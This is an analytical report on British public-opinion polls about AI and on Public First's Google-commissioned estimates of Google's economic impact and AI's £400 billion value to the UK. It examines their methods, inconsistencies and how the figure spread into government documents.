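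The Office for National Statistics (ONS) and King's College London both asked whether people expected to benefit from AI. ONS (2026) surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 and over in Great Britain from 3 to 28 June, choosing them at random from past participants in its surveys. In its survey, 36% agreed AI would benefit them, 27% disagreed and 37% did neither. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over online from 16 to 22 April. In that poll, 27% agreed that "AI will improve my life", 28% thought AI was positive for the UK, and 41% said they were afraid of it.

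The two surveys differ by 9 points on nearly the same question, although neither sponsor was selling AI. ONS first showed respondents a definition of AI that mentioned voice assistants, music recommendations and medical diagnostic tools, which may have brought helpful products to mind. It also asked whether AI would "benefit" people, which is easier to agree with than a claim that it will improve their lives. A result of about 40% on a similar question in Google's tables would not by itself be evidence of bias. A result well above that would be a reason to check the question's wording and whatever came just before it.

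British attitudes were also becoming more negative. The share who told ONS that AI would not benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. The share who said it would benefit them went from 38% to 41% and then to 36% over the same three readings, so most of the overall change came from people who had been neutral. Google's fieldwork took place between the last two readings, so opinion may have shifted further by late 2026.

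Google's larger sample has a nominal margin of error of only 1.3 points, but an online panel still misses some people. In the ONS survey, a third of all adults and two-thirds of those aged 70 and over had not knowingly used AI in the past year, and some of them will never join an online panel. The DSIT (2026) public engagement survey, run by the British government's science and technology department, provided a paper questionnaire for people who could not or would not answer online.

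The answers a poll offers matter as much in Britain as in America. The ONS let people say that the risks and benefits of AI were equal, and 43% did, while 38% saw more risks and 13% more benefits. In POLITICO's version, "more risks", "more benefits" and "don't know" added up to 100% among Trump voters, which left no room for a middle answer. The similar shares who saw more risks, 43% of Americans in POLITICO's poll and 38% of people in Britain in the ONS's, therefore don't show that the two countries felt much the same.

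### How a sponsor can shape a poll

The simplest way for a sponsor to influence a poll is to choose its subject. In January 2026 Public First polled 2,004 British adults for Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, a digital credential that shows its holder is a human and not a bot. In *New polling for Tools for Humanity*, Bezalel (2026) describes a survey about people's experiences online, the effect of AI on websites and social media, scams and fraud, and online verification. These are reasonable topics, but the first three cover the problem the client says it can solve, and the last is the kind of product it offers. The description does not mention the privacy of biometric data, although Tools for Humanity issues its credential after scanning a person's iris.

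The order of questions can add to this effect. People who have just spent several minutes thinking about AI scams will probably find identity checks more appealing than people who haven't. If the questionnaire followed the order of Bezalel's description, its figures on verification are best read as the views of people who had just been thinking about fraud. Fox News warns in the method note to its own AI poll that wording and order can influence results.

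If the same people answered both sets of questions for Google, first listing the Google services they found useful might have led them to judge AI more favourably. The separate tables and the two samples suggest that Public First may have put the two sets to different people, which would remove the problem, but Walkden does not say which sample answered which questions.

Wording can affect results more than either, as the 21-point falls in POLITICO's data centre poll show, and sponsors with nothing to sell can also word questions badly. King's asked people whether AI would eliminate "far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment" or create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. The first answer was chosen by 57% and the second by 17%, while 26% did not know. People who expected a modest loss of jobs had no suitable answer, and many of them may have chosen the gloomier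 one.

The sponsor also decides which results to publicise. King's College London led its press release with the finding that one in five people thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, though 31% expected job losses without unrest. In the DSIT survey, 47% saw easier access to information as a benefit of AI, and 74% worried the information might be inaccurate. An AI company could accurately advertise the first figure and a campaign group the second.

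The best defense of Public First is that its published tables let anyone look for results a client left out of its press release. This protects readers only if somebody opens the files, and only for polls that the client has chosen to make public. A company that commissions several private polls and releases only the most flattering one can still mislead, even if it publishes every table from that poll.

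## The reports for Google on the economic value of AI

In its economic-impact reports for Google, Public First credits Google's existing products with £118 billion of business activity in Britain in 2023 and £140 billion in 2025. It also forecasts that AI as a whole, not just Google's, could create over £400 billion in value for the British economy by 2030. The £118 billion and £400 billion figures both come from Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023). They appear in consecutive sentences of Google's announcement of that report, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), but Public First calculated them separately.

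### How advertising spending becomes £118 billion

Public First does not break the £118 billion down by product. But in its report on 2020, it attributed £55 billion of the total of just over £60 billion to Google's search and advertising tools, and it used the same method for advertising in both reports.

Public First starts with an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC of what British businesses spend on paid search advertising. It multiplies this by Google's market share to get spending on Google Ads, then multiplies the result by 8, assuming that every £1 spent brings businesses £8 in profit.

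Google explains where the 8 comes from on its methodology page. Its former chief economist, Hal Varian, estimated that £1 of search advertising brings in £2. Two academics, Bernard Jansen and Amanda Spink, found that businesses get five clicks on their unpaid search results for every click on an ad. Google treats an unpaid click as 70% as valuable as a paid one. Subtracting the £1 spent on the ad gives:

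2 + (0.7 × 5 × 2) − 1 = 8

The £55 billion estimate for 2020 implies that businesses spent about £6.9 billion on Google Ads, earned the same amount from them after costs, and earned the other £48 billion from unpaid clicks. Seven-eighths of the estimate therefore depends on what businesses would have earned without those unpaid clicks.

The calculation assumes that, without Google, businesses would have earned nothing from the customers who found them through it. But many of those customers would have used another search engine or typed in the company's address. Others would have bought from a competitor, and a sale that moves from one British business to another adds little to national output. In the report on 2020, Public First said that many of its estimates were of "gross impact" because a world without Google is hard to model. It also suggested treating its estimates as a lower bound,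 because it had not been able to measure every benefit. But the gross figures could overstate Google's effect by more than the omissions understate it, so the estimates aren't necessarily a lower bound. The 2023 methodology has no such list of limitations.

The multiplier also relies on research from 2009, including Jansen and Spink's study and Varian's *Online Ad Auctions*. Varian put the value of search advertising at 2 to 2.3 times what advertisers spend. PPC Land's *Google's 2025 U.S. Economic Impact Report*, a critical article on the American version, points out that Google has not adjusted the method for AI-written answers in search results. It cites research by the search-marketing company Ahrefs that linked these answers to a 58% fall in the click-through rate of top-ranking pages. If businesses now got 2.5 unpaid clicks per ad click instead of five, the multiplier would fall from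 8 to 4.5.

PPC Land also notes that the total rises and falls with Google's advertising revenue. If Google charged more for the same clicks, the model would therefore show a larger benefit to advertisers, even though they would be worse off.

Public First says that Google supplied no additional data and does not endorse the estimates. But the multiplier comes from Google, and Google says its economists checked it against internal data, which outsiders cannot see. Google's UK managing director used both headline figures in her foreword to the 2023 report.

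### What the polling is for

In 2023 Public First polled over 4,000 members of the public and 1,000 business leaders. It used the public poll mainly for benefits that it lists separately from business activity, so the £118 billion figure appears to exclude those benefits.

Public First estimated the consumer surplus from Google Search, which is what Search is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Because Search is free, Public First asked people whether they would rather keep it or go without it for a month in return for a payment, which varied at random between £1.25 and £500. It used the share who accepted each amount to draw a demand curve, and found that half of users would give up Search for £39 a month, or almost £500 a year.

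This question accounts for what people would do without Google better than the advertising model does, because anyone who gives up Google for a month can still use another search engine. Its weakness is that nobody actually receives the money or loses access. Only 19% of respondents thought it would be difficult to find a different search engine, so £39 a month looks high.

Public First also estimated the value of digital skills. It asked workers whether they had taught themselves these skills online and whether Google had played an important role. It then assumed that basic skills raise wages by 6% and advanced skills by 15%, and credited the gain to Search. The total is £26 billion in the main text and £30 billion in the methodology.

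### From £118 billion to £140 billion

Public First's *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) reports a 19% rise in business activity since 2023. The table compares its main estimates with earlier ones.

| Estimate for the UK | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business activity supported | Over £60bn | £118bn | £140bn |
| Exports supported by Search and Ads | £6bn | Over £20bn | £23bn |
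| Yearly benefit per consumer | – | About £470 (Search only) | £465 (all free services) |
| Working time saved each week | About 12m hours | Over 17m hours | 51m hours |
| Yearly value of that time | – | £35bn | £42bn |

The 2026 methodology chapter covers the economic modelling in one line and mentions no adjustment for inflation. British consumer prices rose by about 6% between 2023 and 2025, so if the figures are in cash terms, the real increase was closer to 12%.

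Some of the methods clearly changed. The 2023 figures imply a value of about £40 for each hour of work saved (£35 billion divided by 17 million hours a week for 52 weeks), but the 2025 figures imply about £16. In *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity*, Alessi (2026) attributes the 51 million hours to products including Android, Cloud and YouTube, while the 2023 estimate covered only Search and Workspace, Google's office software. The wider scope helps explain the extra hours, but not why each hour is worth so much less. The consumer figures don't match either, because all of Google's free services together cannot be worth less than Search alone unless Search lost value or the measurement changed.

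These estimates are separate from the £140 billion, so they do not prove that the method behind that figure also changed. But readers cannot check this from the 2026 report, and even if the method stayed the same, a 19% rise would largely reflect growth in Google's advertising revenue.

### Reconstructing the £400 billion

To make its forecast for AI, Public First took about 17,000 work tasks in some 800 occupations from O*NET, an American database of occupations. It used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to estimate how likely AI was to cut the time needed for each task by at least half. The firm weighted the tasks by their importance and frequency, worked out what share of each occupation's tasks AI could automate, and matched the American occupations to British ones. Finally, it assumed that generative AI would take 10 to 20 years to have its full effect on the economy.

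Public First does not publish the resulting share of tasks, the path of adoption or the formula that turns saved time into pounds, so nobody can reproduce the £400 billion exactly. The British economy produced about £2.5 trillion in 2022, so £400 billion is 16% of a year's output. Growing by 16% over six or seven years takes annual growth of 2.1% to 2.5%, which is close to the 2.6% that Public First gives as the equivalent annual rate.

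The £400 billion therefore probably means extra output a year by 2030, because a total of £400 billion over seven years would need far less growth. It is unclear whether the 2.6% is AI's contribution alone or the growth of the whole economy. If it is AI's contribution alone, Britain would have to grow by almost 4% a year once ordinary growth is added. If it is the growth of the whole economy, some of the £400 billion would have come without AI.

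Either way, the forecast requires large time savings. For the country to produce 16% more in the same hours by 2030, AI would have to save about 14% of all working time. That is equivalent to halving the time spent on roughly 28% of the country's work, and workers would have to put the freed hours to equally valuable use. Public First's own estimate is smaller, at just over 100 hours a year for the average worker. At £40 an hour for about 33 million workers, this comes to around £130 billion, a third of the forecast total.

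The timing is also hard to explain. If AI's full effect arrives evenly over 10 to 20 years from 2023, 35% to 70% of it would have arrived by 2030. A gain of £400 billion by 2030 would then imply an eventual gain of between £570 billion and £1.1 trillion a year, or up to 46% of the 2022 economy.

The method does not subtract the cost of buying AI and reorganising work around it, or the output lost when people lose their jobs and do not find new ones. Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023), a news story, warned that the estimate left out the impact on some jobs and businesses.

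Public First has since made its modelling more detailed. Its *Hong Kong Economic Opportunity Report 2026* (2026) holds capital per worker constant when converting higher productivity into output, and models research and development (R&D) separately. It assumes that 60% of R&D spending goes on labour, which AI can make more productive. In the model, the extra research adds to a stock of knowledge after five years, and that stock then loses 13.7% of its value each year.

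If AI made researchers 20% more productive in a country that spends £10 billion a year on R&D, the country would gain research worth £1.2 billion a year (60% of 20% of £10 billion). The extra research from 2026 would start to affect output in 2031, and by 2036 it would have lost about half its value. On these assumptions, only research done by 2025 could affect output in 2030, so faster research could not account for much of the £400 billion.

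### *AI Works* and the missing half

In April 2025 Google began saying that half of the £400 billion depended on workers adopting AI. The claim comes from Public First's *AI Works* (2025), a study of a Google pilot that trained school staff, trade union members and people in small businesses to use AI. Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns* reported the claim alongside a "call to arms" from Google's head of European operations.

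Public First carried out the research, and Rachel Wolf, its chief executive, repeated the claim in a foreword. But the study attributes the figure only to "subsequent analysis", which found "up to half", and gives no reference. The nearest published calculation is in Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, a report for Microsoft, which estimates that a five-year delay in rolling out AI would cut the gain by over £150 billion. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 method, which counts time saved on people's tasks, so almost all of that gain, not just half, should depend on somebody adopting AI.

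The pilot gives better evidence that training increases use. Daily use of AI among women rose from 18% before the training to 45% three months after it. The pilot had no control group, but Public First's polls of all workers offer a rough substitute. In those polls, the share using generative AI at work rose only from 28% to 34% over about the same period.

The evidence on time saved is weaker. Participants estimated that AI saved them 122 hours a year, which Public First presents as 22% more than the 100 hours it had modelled. But about 300 people answered the final survey, all of them had taken the training, and those who found AI useful may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also picked a range of hours from memory. Public First acknowledges that the pilot was "not a formal academic study".

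The firm handled the results less carefully in 2026. Its report reprints the pilot's figures in a chart, with a note that some values are "illustrative" and based on words such as "tripled" and "doubled". The chart shows daily use in small businesses rising from 20% to 40%, but *AI Works* gives 29% and 60%.

The 2026 report also overstates how much better advanced AI users do at work. It says they were 84% more likely than other workers to have been promoted in the past year, after controlling for age, education, sector and other traits, and Alessi repeated the figure in Google's announcement. According to the methodology, the 84% is an increase in the odds of promotion, not the likelihood. If 20% of other workers were promoted, 84% higher odds would mean 31% of advanced users were, making them 57% more likely to be promoted. The error is larger for common outcomes. The report says advanced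 users are 87% more likely to feel confident in their abilities at work, but if 80% of other workers felt confident, advanced users would be only 10% more likely to. Public First does warn that these associations do not show that AI caused the promotions.

### How the forecast compares with other evidence

Independent estimates are much lower than Public First's. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as Britain. Over seven years that comes to between 3% and 9%, compared with Public First's 16%.

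*The UK's £1 Trillion AI Opportunity*, by the consulting firm BCG, builds on both of these methods and arrives at the familiar figure of around £400 billion, the cumulative amount that broad use of off-the-shelf AI tools could add to GDP over a decade. BCG expects productivity to rise by about 0.3 points a year, which would make annual output roughly £90 billion higher at the end of the ten years. The most likely scenario in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* is a gain of more than £300 billion a year, but not until 2050. The institute expects AI to add between 0.1% and 1% to GDP over the first five years.

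AI has improved faster than many economists assumed, and Acemoglu relied on experiments with early chatbots, so the lowest estimates now look too cautious. The date is the weakest part of Public First's forecast. British GDP grew by a little over 1% in both 2024 and 2025, and productivity growth was still weak in mid-2026. To average 2.6% a year from 2023 to 2030, the economy would have to grow by more than 3% a year from 2026. Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for the shortfall now that, by Google's own figures, the share of workers using AI has risen from 34% in 2025 to 73% in 2026. But the two surveys may not have used the same definition, and most of these workers were still beginners or intermediate users.

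### How a Google figure became a government estimate

When Google announced the £400 billion estimate in July 2023, it said AI could create this value "under the right conditions". Bdaily attributed the estimate to Google, while Search Engine Journal's *Google Predicts £400 Billion Economic Boost From AI In UK* reported that Google had commissioned it from Public First.

Google used the figures to argue for policies. The 2023 report already contained its proposals for a national skills service, more public spending on research and "pro-innovation" regulation. Google's *UK AI Opportunity Agenda* cites the £400 billion as a finding of "Google and Public First's" report. In *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle* (Weinstein, 2025), the company used the £200 billion at risk to support a call for guaranteed AI training for all public sector workers.

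The figure also appeared in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Later that year Skills England, the government's skills agency, published a report on AI skills. Its *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) takes the £400 billion from the Action Plan and names the Google report as the original source, but the passage does not mention that Google paid for the Google report. In its press release, Skills England credited the Action Plan. National Technology News' *New government measures address ‘major AI skills gap’* then said the government had "previously estimated" the £400 billion. Google's director of public policy welcomed the agency's work, according to Workplace Journal's *Businesses face £400bn growth loss without urgent AI skills boost* (2025).

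In January 2026, *AI Skills Boost* (Smith, 2026), a Skills England blog post, said AI could add £400 billion by 2030 but gave no source for the figure. The post introduced a programme of free courses developed by companies including Google. *Government expands free national AI training programme* (Jones, 2026), which covered the same programme, gave a different figure for AI adoption of up to £140 billion in annual output. This figure is unrelated to the £140 billion that Public First credits to Google's products.

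The government's estimate for the training itself was far smaller. In its explainer, also called *AI Skills Boost*, it assumed that 10 million trained workers would each produce 1% more, adding over £7.5 billion a year. It called this figure "highly uncertain".
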